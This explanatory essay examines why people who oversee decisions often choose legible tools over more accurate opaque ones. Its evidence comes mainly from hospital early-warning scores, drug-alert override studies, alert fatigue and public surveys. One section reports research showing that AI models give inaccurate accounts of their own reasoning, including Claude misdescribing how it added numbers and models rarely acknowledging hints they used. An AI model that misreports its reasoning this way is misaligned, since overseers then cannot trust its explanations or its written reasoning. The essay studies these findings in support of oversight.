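# Why overseers choose legible but weaker AI tools, and what that costs oversight

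## What is a legible tool, and what is oversight?

Hospitals use early warning scores to spot patients on ordinary wards who are getting worse, so that staff can step in before a patient dies or needs intensive care. A ward can choose a points system that a nurse adds up at the bedside, or a machine-learning model that finds more of these patients but gives the nurse only a number. The same choice comes up wherever people answer for decisions they make with a machine's help. They often want a tool whose reasoning they can follow, and that tool is not always the most accurate one.

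The points system in English hospitals is the National Early Warning Score, now in its second version, NEWS2. NHS England mandates it for acute hospitals and ambulances, according to the review *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*. The nurse takes six routine measurements, looks up the points for each on a chart, adds 2 if the patient needs supplemental oxygen, and sums them. The Royal College of Physicians, the British professional body behind the score, sets the triggers in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). A total of 5 requires an urgent review, and 7 requires an emergency assessment. Suppose an alert patient on room air breathes 22 times a minute and has an oxygen saturation of 94%, a systolic blood pressure of 105, a pulse of 95 and a temperature of 37.5°C. On the College's chart, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), the breathing rate scores 2 points,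 and the saturation, blood pressure and pulse score 1 each. The total is 5, so a doctor should review the patient urgently. The nurse can also see that with a pulse of 90 the total would have been 4, below the trigger.

The machine-learning alternative is eCART, made by AgileMD. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, built the current version from 97 inputs, including age, laboratory values and recent trends. They used gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The model gives a score from 0 to 100, and nobody on a ward could retrace by hand how it gave a patient a 97.

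*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared eCART with the original NEWS on the records of 362,926 hospital stays. At the high-risk threshold, eCART would have caught 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS while alerting on 4,809 fewer patients. At the moderate threshold, it would have caught 66 fewer deteriorations while alerting on 41,540 fewer patients. These results call for some caution because AgileMD is among the authors' affiliations. Opacity did not by itself make a score more accurate, since NEWS, which is added up by hand, beat both of the other proprietary AI scores in the comparison.

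### Three meanings of "legible"

A tool is legible if its user can follow how it gets from input to output, and opaque otherwise. The points score is legible, while a large neural network is opaque, as is eCART for the nurse. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives a strict test called simulatability: a person should be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation behind the prediction. Passing depends on the model's size as much as its type. The points score passes with its seven chart entries, but a rule list thousands of lines long fails, however plain each line is. Lipton notes that a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules.

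A vendor can also leave the model opaque and attach an explanation, such as a list of the factors that raised the score or a heat map laid over a scan. This added explanation is produced separately from the model's computation and may not match it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that it cannot match everywhere, because a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model, and users could then throw the opaque model away. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user may have no way of telling when. Even an explanation that matched every output could misdescribe how the model reached them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race, so an explanation that cites race could reproduce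 the predictions fairly well even though the model does not use race.

The mismatch is easy to miss in language models because their explanations read so well. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Claude, the company's own model. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the standard method of carrying the 1. The researchers traced its internal computation and instead found two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other determining its last digit.

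Reasoning that a model writes out before it answers is a mixed case, because the written steps may or may not feed into the answer. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes a model that wrote coherent steps for a two-digit multiplication but got the answer by direct recall. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews many such results. In one experiment, researchers put an answer in the prompt as a hint, and two leading models of early 2025 acknowledged it only about 25% and 39% of the time. Barez and colleagues concede that tests of this kind may overstate the problem. Still, 14 of the 35 medical AI papers in their sample based central claims on the assumption that written reasoning is a true account of the model's workings. They would keep using written reasoning for monitoring, which requires less than a full explanation. It requires monitorability,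 which is how well a monitor can predict properties of a system's behaviour from what the monitor can observe.

The remaining meaning of "legible" concerns only the answer. An output is checkable if a less capable person or program can test whether it is correct. For example, if a program returns two factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them to check the answer without knowing how the program found them. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "legibility" in this sense and splits it into two conditions. Completeness requires the system to produce correct solutions and the checker to accept them. Soundness requires the checker to reject every incorrect solution, including those built to fool it. Training a model to meet such conditions can make it less accurate, a loss researchers call the legibility tax.

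Each of these properties can exist without the others. The nurse can follow every step of NEWS2, but when the total reaches 5 she cannot test whether the patient will be in intensive care tomorrow. When an opaque model reports a bleed on a head scan, the radiologist cannot follow how it reached that result, but can check the scan for the bleed. A hospital that asks its suppliers for "explainable AI" can easily end up with an opaque model that forecasts deterioration and lists contributing factors. The forecast comes with an explanation, but its user can neither follow how the model produced it nor check whether it is right.

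### Decision support, alerts and overrides

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice. Its simplest form is the rule-based alert, such as a warning that appears when a doctor prescribes a drug listed as an allergy in the patient's record. Risk scores estimate how likely an event is. Churpek and colleagues trace the development of these scores from ones that staff add up by hand, through logistic regression (a statistical formula that a calculator or spreadsheet can handle), to machine learning. The newest form is the language model. A clinician can describe a case to it in ordinary words and get back a suggested diagnosis with reasons.

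Overriding a tool means dismissing its alert or rejecting its advice and proceeding as first intended. An override is appropriate if expert reviewers later judge that it was right for that patient. A workaround gets the task done while avoiding the tool or its safeguard, as when a nurse scans a spare copy of a patient's barcode instead of the wristband. Workarounds may not appear in the override log, so the log can make a tool look better accepted than it is. Alert fatigue occurs when people pay less attention to alerts and respond to them less after seeing many, most of them unhelpful.

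The number of unhelpful alerts depends on three quantities, which the counts from Edelson and colleagues illustrate. Of the 362,926 stays, 16,693 involved a deterioration, meaning death on the ward or transfer from the ward to intensive care. A NEWS of 7 or more flagged 51,491 stays, of which 11,238 involved a deterioration.

- Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the tool flags: 11,238 of 16,693, or 67%.
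- Specificity is the share of patients without the problem whom the tool leaves alone, here 88%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that point to a real problem: 11,238 of 51,491, or 22%.

At the matching threshold, the same calculations give eCART a sensitivity of 76%, a specificity of 90% and a positive predictive value of 27%. (Per set of observations, the unit the study used for its headline comparison, the positive predictive values are lower, at 19% for NEWS and 23% for eCART.) Nearly four in five NEWS alerts were false despite a specificity of 88%, because deterioration is rare and the 12% of stable patients who triggered an alert outnumbered the 67% of sick patients who did. At the lower trigger of 5 points, staff do even more checking. *Predicting patient deterioration with physiological data using AI*, a review protocol, cites a figure of 8.2 patients evaluated for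 each real event under NEWS2, which is a positive predictive value of about 12%. At these rates, clinicians who have learned to expect a false alarm are usually right.

### Four cases of advice and response

Advice is right or wrong, and the person receiving it accepts or rejects it.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Good advice used | Good advice lost (under-reliance) |
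| **Advice is wrong** | Error goes through (over-reliance) | Error caught |

An override rate counts rejections of correct and incorrect advice together. Clinicians override a large share of some kinds of alert, and nobody can tell from the rate alone whether they are catching errors or discarding good advice. An overseer should have what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly.

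A made-up example shows why both columns matter. Suppose a tool is right 90 times in 100. An overseer who accepts everything gets 90 right answers. A second overseer overrides the tool 20 times, correcting 8 of its 10 errors but also replacing 12 correct answers with wrong ones. She has caught 80% of the tool's errors but finishes with 86 right answers. She may still be worth having if a missed error does far more harm than a needless correction, but counting only the errors she caught would overstate how well she did.

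Experimenters can get a finer measure by recording what the person thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does this, then counts how often people switched when their first judgement was wrong and the advice was right, and how often they held firm when their first judgement was right and the advice was wrong. Someone who always defers scores perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second. The grid in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) also includes cases where the advice is about as good as the person's own answer, so following it and ignoring it are both harmless.

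The two bad cells have well-known psychological causes. Automation bias is accepting a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's advice even though it is more accurate than one's own judgement. These biases don't explain every case in the two cells. A nurse who trusts a falsely low score for a patient with no other sign of trouble has been unlucky, and a doctor who rejects a correct alert from a tool that is usually wrong may have been reasonable. Remedies for one error can also worsen the other. Telling staff to distrust the machine will make them accept less bad advice but reject more good advice, unless they also get better at telling the two apart.

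### What an overseer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed. It judges the effectiveness of oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. On this view, effective oversight has to catch and correct errors, and a reviewer's signature on a form is not enough.

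The overseer must be able to notice that something may be wrong. Gaube and colleagues break this into having the relevant information, detecting the cue in it, and interpreting the cue correctly. A radiologist who sees only the final report, without the scan, lacks the relevant information. A radiologist who has the scan, but whose attention has drifted after a long run of correct results, misses the model's rare mistake.

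The overseer must also be able to recognize when the tool is wrong, either from what they already know or by checking. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call this epistemic access, which requires knowing enough to see a risk and what would reduce it. They think explanations may help, but their account doesn't require the overseer to follow the tool's every step. A second scan or a blood test, for example, can provide the necessary knowledge. This is the hardest requirement to meet when the tool is better than its overseer, because the overseer is then more often the one who is wrong when they disagree.

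Finally, the overseer needs the authority and the time to intervene. The Royal College of Physicians explicitly says that a professional's concern should always override the score where they think it necessary to escalate care. It does not give them the same authority to ignore a high score. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. They add that the overseer must be alert enough to act and must want to reduce the risk.

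When designing oversight, it is easy to overlook how much time overseers need. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave subject experts 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer, which would have allowed about 15 seconds for each, and found this approach ineffective and frustrating. An organisation that sets up oversight this way has someone to blame for errors but little chance of catching them, which Gaube and colleagues describe as an illusion of control.

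## How often do clinicians override alerts, and are they right?

Clinicians override most drug alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of interaction alerts, which warn a prescriber that two medicines may harm a patient in combination. The pooled override rate was 79.8%, and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

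Rates for allergy alerts can be higher still. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy alerts they received in 2023. They overrode alerts almost as often when the recorded reaction was life-threatening, such as anaphylaxis (98.5%), as when it was not (98.9%). *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians in Saudi Arabia overrode 95% of 4.4 million medication alerts and recorded no reason in 37.7% of cases.

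Some published override rates are probably too low, because an alert can be logged as heeded even when the doctor soon orders the same drug again. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, read the patient records behind 382 alerts in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. Of these alerts, 182 were logged as heeded, but in at least 155 of those cases the doctor ordered the same drug for the same patient again within 48 hours.

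### Were the overrides right?

To find out whether clinicians were right to override, researchers have to open the patients' records and judge each case.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined how often prescribers overrode drug interaction alerts, and whether they were right to, at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Prescribers received 24,849 of these alerts between 2009 and 2011 and overrode 60% of them. That rate is near the bottom of the usual range, which the hospital group achieved by pruning its alert rules over several years to cut false alarms. The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. A panel of a physician and a pharmacist judged 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as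 a sharp fall in blood pressure (45 cases) or serotonin syndrome, a toxic excess of the chemical messenger serotonin (34 cases).

An override could be judged appropriate based on what the prescriber promised to do, even if they didn't do it. In 121 of the 338 appropriate overrides, the prescriber selected "will monitor as recommended" as the reason, but charts showed monitoring in only 43 of those cases. Prescribers did what their stated reason called for in 214 of the 338. If only overrides with follow-through count as appropriate, the share of appropriate overrides drops from 68% to 43%.

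*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined kidney alerts in the same 36 practices over the same three years. These alerts appeared when a doctor prescribed a drug that a patient with weak kidneys should avoid or take at a lower dose. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of the 4,120 alerts, usually on the grounds that the patient had tolerated the drug before. The team reviewed 289 of the overrides and judged only 85 (29.4%) appropriate. They accepted fewer than 5% of the overrides for new prescriptions and a larger share of those for renewals.

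The Seoul study differs from both, because Park and colleagues judged the alerts as well as the responses. They chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and left out interactions. Most of the alerts concerned the dose. Each appeared as a line of text within the order screen, and the doctor did not have to click anything to carry on. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse decided that 28 of the 382 alerts, or 7.3%, were relevant to the patient concerned. They judged the doctor's response appropriate in 353 cases, or 92.4%. The counts fit the grid of good and bad advice from the previous section:

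| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode the alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert relevant (28)** | 13 | 15 |
| **Alert irrelevant (354)** | 14 | 340 |

The doctors ignored almost all of the irrelevant alerts, which made up nearly the whole sample. They followed 14 of them, and the reviewers judged 8 of those responses wrong and could not decide about the other 6. But the doctors also ignored 15 of the 28 alerts that mattered. A department with these results could truthfully report that its doctors respond correctly to 92% of alerts, even though they miss more than half of the alerts that matter.

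### Why the figures are so far apart

Of the three headline figures, Slight's and Cho's give the share of *overrides* that were appropriate, while Park's 7.3% is the share of *alerts* that were relevant. The Seoul doctors did best on the first measure, since 340 of their 355 overrides (96%) were appropriate. The 7.3% is low partly because Park and colleagues chose frequently overridden alerts, expecting them to be less relevant. They blame the rest on the alert rules, which ignored the individual patient's condition.

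The gap between 68.2% and 29.4% is harder to explain away, because the two studies covered the same practices, years and record system, and shared several researchers. Some of the gap may be real, if doctors judge interactions better than kidney risk, but the standard of proof also differed. In the interaction study, the panel worked from categories of dangerous combinations and passed any override whose combination fell outside them. In the kidney study, the reviewers wanted evidence in the record, such as a stable trend in kidney function over six months or support for the prescriber's stated reason. An override made for a good but unrecorded reason could therefore fail in the kidney study even if it would have passed in the interaction study.

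The share of overrides judged appropriate can depend mostly on the standard reviewers use. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected 23 studies and found that this share ranged from 0% to 95% for interaction alerts and from 27% to 87.5% for kidney alerts. One of the 23, by Nanji and colleagues, probably drew on the same pool of alerts as Slight's study, since both covered outpatients in the same three years, shared several authors, and found a 60% override rate for interaction alerts. Yet Nanji's reviewers judged 12% of the interaction overrides appropriate, compared with 68% in Slight's study.

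Reviewers on the same team usually agree. Poly and colleagues report kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that two people can apply the same criteria consistently, but a different team may use different criteria. In Seoul, even reviewers on the same team agreed poorly about whether doctors had responded well, with a kappa of 0.28, so the 92.4% figure is uncertain.

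In *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020) examined more than 16,000 drug interaction alerts in a newly installed commercial system. Clinicians overrode nearly 96% of the alerts, and reviewers judged 45.4% of those overrides appropriate. Clinicians overrode high-priority alerts somewhat less often, at 87%, but reviewers judged only 0.5% of those overrides appropriate.

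Inappropriate overrides do not always cause harm. Edrees and colleagues counted 5.1 adverse drug events per 100 overrides, far fewer than the overrides their reviewers judged inappropriate. But Masud and colleagues cite earlier work in which inappropriate overrides carried six times the risk of an adverse drug event.

Because the criteria are so unsettled, no single figure for "appropriate overrides" means much by itself. The differences between types of alert are more consistent. In Poly's review, 63% to 100% of overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate, compared with 14% to 57% for alerts about drugs for older patients.

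### Why a sensible clinician learns to dismiss alerts

Suppose that 1 prescription in 100 has a real problem. An alert system catches 90% of the problems and stays silent on 90% of the safe prescriptions, which sounds like a good system. In 1,000 orders:

- 10 orders have a problem, and the system flags 9 of them.
- 990 orders are safe, and the system flags 99 of them.
- The doctor sees 108 alerts, of which 9 are real.

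Nine of the 108 alerts are correct and the other 99 are false. That is a positive predictive value of 8.3%, close to what Park and colleagues found in Seoul.

A new doctor does not know that 11 in 12 alerts are false, but she soon gets a feel for it. There is a 42% chance that her first ten alerts are all false ((11/12)^10). Her experience may make the system look worse than it is, because she notices each interruption from a false alarm but never sees the problems she prevents by heeding a real alert. If she dismisses every alert unread, she is right about 99 of 108, or 92%, and catches none of the nine problems.

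Reading all the alerts also takes time. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, 108 checks take 54 minutes, or six minutes for each real problem. That is a short time to spend finding a problem that could kill the patient, but a long time for a mild rash. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), clinicians interviewed at Brigham and Women's Hospital described similar trade-offs. One found false positives tolerable "for things that are more serious". Another often disagreed with the sepsis flag and could not recall ever catching a new case because of it.

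A doctor has to decide how much attention an alert deserves before reading it. If she habitually dismisses alerts, she saves time on the 99 false ones but also dismisses the 9 real ones. Physicians in Alabama told Masud and colleagues that they often expect an allergy alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option, to get past it. That would help explain why they overrode alerts for anaphylaxis about as often as alerts for itching.

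Making the system more sensitive hardly helps. If it caught all 10 problems, the doctor would see 109 alerts, and 9% of them would be real. Raising the specificity from 90% to 99% helps far more, because she would see about 19 alerts and nearly half would be real. Aiming the alerts at riskier prescriptions also helps. If 5 orders in 100 had a problem, 32% of the original system's alerts would be real. The arithmetic is the same for anyone who screens many requests for a rare problem, including people who approve the actions of AI agents.

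### Overload or repetition?

Researchers usually attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, but they use the term for two different mechanisms. One is overload, in which clinicians get more alerts than they have time or attention to sort. The other is desensitization, in which clinicians respond less to an alert because they have seen it so often. A hospital would remove uninformative alerts to reduce overload, but might retire old alerts or change how they look to counter desensitization.

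Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested the two explanations against each other in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, covering about 1.3 million reminders (for example, that a vaccination was due) and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder per visit. The likelihood fell by a further 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients and visits made no difference to whether clinicians accepted reminders.

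If clinicians were becoming desensitized, they should accept a new reminder often at first and then less over time. Ancker and colleagues could follow six new reminders, and only one showed this pattern. It was a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, and acceptance probably fell because patients who came late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

This is decent evidence for overload, but the case against desensitization is weaker. Six reminders are very few, and the clinicians were already getting about 4,000 a year each, so they may have become numb before the study began. They also accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, which left almost no room for a decline. The finding about repeats fits either explanation. Ancker and colleagues treat repeated alerts as uninformative and so as a source of overload, but repetition is also what would desensitize clinicians. Once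 a clinician had overridden a drug alert, she overrode 99.9% of its repeats for that patient, which could reflect habit or the same sound judgement each time.

Earlier studies, which Ancker and colleagues summarise, also give mixed evidence for overload. One study found more inappropriate overrides when more noncritical alerts arrived at the same time, but an influential review found no link across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. The best evidence for desensitization comes from alerts that asked doctors to refer patients to a clinical trial. The response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

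But acceptance does not always decline over time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) tracks an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors accepted it 60% of the time in both 2020 and 2024, and never more than 66% in between. The alert appeared only 2,361 times in five years, so these rates do not show what would happen if doctors saw it every day.

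Ancker and colleagues also mention probability matching, the tendency to act on a signal about as often as doing so proves right. On this account, a clinician whose alerts are real one time in twelve would come to act on roughly one in twelve. She would disregard alerts because most had been false, not because she had grown used to them, so changing their colour would not restore her attention for long. This explanation fits the worked example and most of the New York results, but none of these studies tested it directly.

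### The problem of measuring fatigue

The debate is hard to settle because few researchers say how they would recognise alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts. Only one gave a working definition of fatigue, and it counted alerts, which measures a suspected cause instead of the condition. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

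An override rate is a poor measure of whether clinicians are right to override alerts, because tiredness, bad rules and good judgement can all raise it. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study of junior doctors, one participant said the alerts were too ineffective for staff to rely on, "so there's no fatigue involved". That doctor's overrides would look the same in a log as an exhausted colleague's.

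Ray and colleagues propose a stricter test for alert fatigue. Researchers would establish how often clinicians respond appropriately to alerts, then look for a significant and lasting fall from that baseline after allowing for other influences. They say this measure still needs testing. It would be laborious, because someone has to judge the responses repeatedly, but it distinguishes a clinician who has stopped paying attention from one who was right to override all along. The studies by Slight, Cho and Park each judged a sample of cases without following the same clinicians' judgement over time, so none can show fatigue in this sense.

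The best way to reduce inappropriate overrides depends on why clinicians make them. Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the most overrides overall. They argue that if clinicians were simply fatigued, override rates should be similar for every type of alert. These clinicians may instead have underestimated how dangerous the interactions were. If so, showing the severity more clearly could help, while cutting the number of interaction alerts would do little good and might remove some that matter.

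### Fewer, tiered and role-specific alerts

The standard advice is to show fewer alerts. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) recommends limiting interaction alerts to severe risks and suppressing them for drugs that belong to the same standard set of orders. In Alabama, Masud and colleagues found that 70% of allergy alerts concerned a drug the patient had already received, and in 52% the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy. They suggest that a hospital could probably suppress such alerts safely. But a record that the patient received the drug doesn't show that the patient had no reaction, and a doctor may have given it by overriding an earlier alert without reading it.

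The measured gains from pruning are modest. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that retired irrelevant interaction alerts, after which the pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. Even that drop may overstate the benefit to patients. Suppose the doctor with 108 alerts, 9 of them real, heeds 3 of the real ones and overrides the other 105 alerts, a rate of 97%. If the hospital removes 60 false alerts, she overrides 45 of 48, or 94%. Her override rate falls and she saves some time, but she still catches only 3 of the 9 real problems.

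Pruning alerts, as the AMIA advises, protects patients only if clinicians then attend more closely to the alerts that remain. If they do, a hospital can gain even from a less sensitive system. Suppose that stricter settings flag 7 of the 10 problems instead of 9, but raise 10 false alarms instead of 99. If doctors acted on a third of the real alerts before and act on four-fifths now, they catch between five and six problems instead of three. If their habits do not change, they catch two or three, which is slightly worse than before.

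Tiering keeps more of the alerts but interrupts prescribers only for the serious ones. The practices that Slight and colleagues studied used three levels. Prescribers had to stop one of the drugs if the interaction was life-threatening, and cancel the order or give a reason if it was serious. For lesser interactions, the system showed a notice without interrupting them. Prescribers overrode 60% of the middle-level alerts, which is lower than the 80% average in O'Sullivan's review, although a comparison between hospitals can't show that tiering caused the difference. Even in the practices Slight studied, after years of pruning alerts, nearly a third of the sampled overrides were inappropriate.

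Hospitals can also send different alerts to different staff. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) compared override rates under several designs and concluded that tailoring alerts to clinical roles is promising. But a lower override rate does not show that clinicians caught more errors. Hospitals could also focus on the prescribers who trigger the most alerts. In the data from Cho and colleagues, 40 of the 584 prescribers who triggered kidney alerts accounted for almost half of those alerts and overrode 90.5% of them, so a hospital could talk to those 40 directly.

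### Legibility did not secure attention

All these drug alerts are simple rules that anyone can read. The kidney alert, for example, appeared when the drug was on a list and the patient's estimated creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, was below 50 millilitres a minute. Links on the screen showed the patient's value and offered alternative drugs, so a doctor could see in seconds why the alert had appeared. Legibility alone does not secure attention, since prescribers still overrode 78% of these kidney alerts, and reviewers judged seven in ten of the overrides they examined to be wrong.

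Legibility sometimes makes it easier to dismiss an alert correctly. Only 9.7% of the allergy alerts in Alabama involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list; the rest involved a related one. A doctor who sees that a recorded morphine allergy triggered an alert on a codeine order, and who knows that the patient took codeine last month without trouble, understands the rule and has found a case it doesn't fit. But prescribers may also have a stock excuse for overriding a familiar rule. In a subset of 250 overrides that Cho and colleagues analysed, prescribers justified 180 by writing that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and reviewers judged only 58 of those overrides appropriate.

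One objection is that many alerts are poorly explained. Poly and colleagues list unclear content among the causes of overrides and want alerts to include their rationale. *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (Litchfield, 2025) reviewed nine studies of general practitioners' views and found that they too wanted information to help them understand an alert. The practitioners also complained that alerts were too numerous, inaccurate and insensitive to context, problems that explanations would not fix. None of these studies compared a legible alert with an opaque one of equal accuracy, so legibility may still help a little, and the record of opaque predictive models needs to be examined separately.

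The painkiller alert suggests that doctors are more likely to accept an alert that gives them new information. Its rule is as simple as the others, but it uses a genetic test result that the doctor may not have had in mind. Doctors accepted the alert 96% of the time when the patient had not taken this type of painkiller before, compared with 40% when the patient had.

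## Who asks for legible tools, and why?

Most clinicians tell researchers they want explainable AI, even though they ignore many alerts whose rules they could read in seconds. Diprose and colleagues surveyed 170 physicians about a risk calculator and found that 88% preferred explainable AI to the unexplainable kind. Physicians also understood and trusted the tool more when it was explainable. But van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) point out in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* that nobody asked the physicians to give up any accuracy in return. Few people would turn down an explanation if two calculators were equally accurate, but it is harder to know what they would choose if the explainable one were less accurate.

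### Two citizens' juries

Van der Veer's team put that choice to two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, in February 2019. A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people, selected to resemble the wider population, who hear expert witnesses and then vote on a question of policy. Each jury had 18 members and sat for five days. The jurors compared three automated systems:

- System A followed rules written by experts. It was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to end.
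- System B was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It matched a human expert, and people could learn which variables mattered but not how they mattered.
- System C used deep learning. It was more accurate than a human expert and gave no explanation.

The jurors voted on the systems in four settings: diagnosing strokes, matching donor kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and a criminal justice case that depended on the risk of reoffending.

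| Setting | A: legible, below expert | B: partly explained, expert level | C: opaque, above expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stroke** | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| **Kidney transplant** | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| **Recruitment** | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| **Criminal justice** | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In health care, 86% and 92% of jurors chose the opaque system, and only one of 72 votes went to the legible one. In criminal justice, the legible system came first.

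The jurors' reasons were mostly about how an explanation would be useful. One compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner needs to know that she has won but not the order of the balls. Others noted that stroke patients rarely ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. By contrast, a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, and jurors also doubted that there was one best person for a job. In the criminal justice case, they worried that the data were biased and wanted people to be able to find the bias and challenge the decision.

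The contrast between settings may owe something to the witnesses. In the health scenarios, the jurors heard from a kidney patient and a stroke support worker, who spoke for the people affected. In the other two they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would be using the systems. The researchers also chose the accuracy levels to make the options clearly different, so the votes do not tell us how people would respond to a small gap. (How large the gap is in practice is the subject of the next section.)

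More importantly for oversight, the jurors voted as potential patients. Patients already leave most diagnoses to someone else, as van der Veer and colleagues note, so relying on a machine whose reasoning they can't follow is a smaller change for them than for doctors.

### How the question changes the answer

A Danish survey seems to contradict the juries. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) ran a conjoint survey. They asked 1,027 adults to make 12 choices each between imaginary hospital AI systems that differed in several features at once, and inferred from those choices how much each feature counted. Whether a physician remained responsible for the decision counted most, with 46.8% of the total weight. Explainability had 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8%, and performance only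 6.6%.

The weight of a feature in the survey reflects the gap between the best and worst versions offered. The worst performance offered was "equally good" as a physician's, because Ploug and colleagues assumed that no hospital would introduce anything worse. They acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have made performance count for more. The 6.6% is therefore the weight people gave to improving on a physician. It doesn't measure how they feel about a tool that makes more mistakes than their doctor, so the survey doesn't show that Danes care four times as much about explanation as about accuracy.

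Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, repeated the survey with 596 people in Singapore. They got a similar ranking, with 31.5% for responsibility and 27.7% for explainability, but their survey also didn't include a system worse than a doctor.

In an American survey, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 adults to choose between visits at which an AI would diagnose a rash. The AI's performance ranged from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit with the best AI than one with the worst, and 18.4 points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. But 19.1 of the 32.5 points came from the AI reaching the level of a general practitioner.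 If the survey had left out the worst option, as the Danish team did, performance would have made a difference of only 13.4 points, and the clinician's presence would have seemed more important than performance. The survey did not include explainability as a feature, so its results do not measure how much people would have valued it.

The Danish scores also allow a closer comparison with the juries. Ploug and colleagues estimated a score for each version of each feature, and a system's appeal is the sum of its scores. Leaving out the features that stay the same, three possible systems compare as follows:

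| System | Explanation | Performance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **As good as a physician, and as explainable** | 1.11 | −0.32 | 0.79 |
| **As good as a physician, but less explainable** | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.59 |
| **Significantly better than a physician, no explanation** | −0.84 | 0.27 | −0.57 |

On these averages, Danes would give up a significant improvement in performance to get an explanation as good as a physician's. The citizens' juries never had that option, because their fully explained system was worse than an expert. Their closest choice was between B and C, which resemble the second and third rows here. The Danish scores for those rows are almost equal, but the jurors chose C by 64 votes to 7 across the two health scenarios. The remaining disagreement may come from the jurors' five days of evidence, which gave them time to think about rejected kidneys and missed strokes, while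 the Danes read only that a system was "significantly better".

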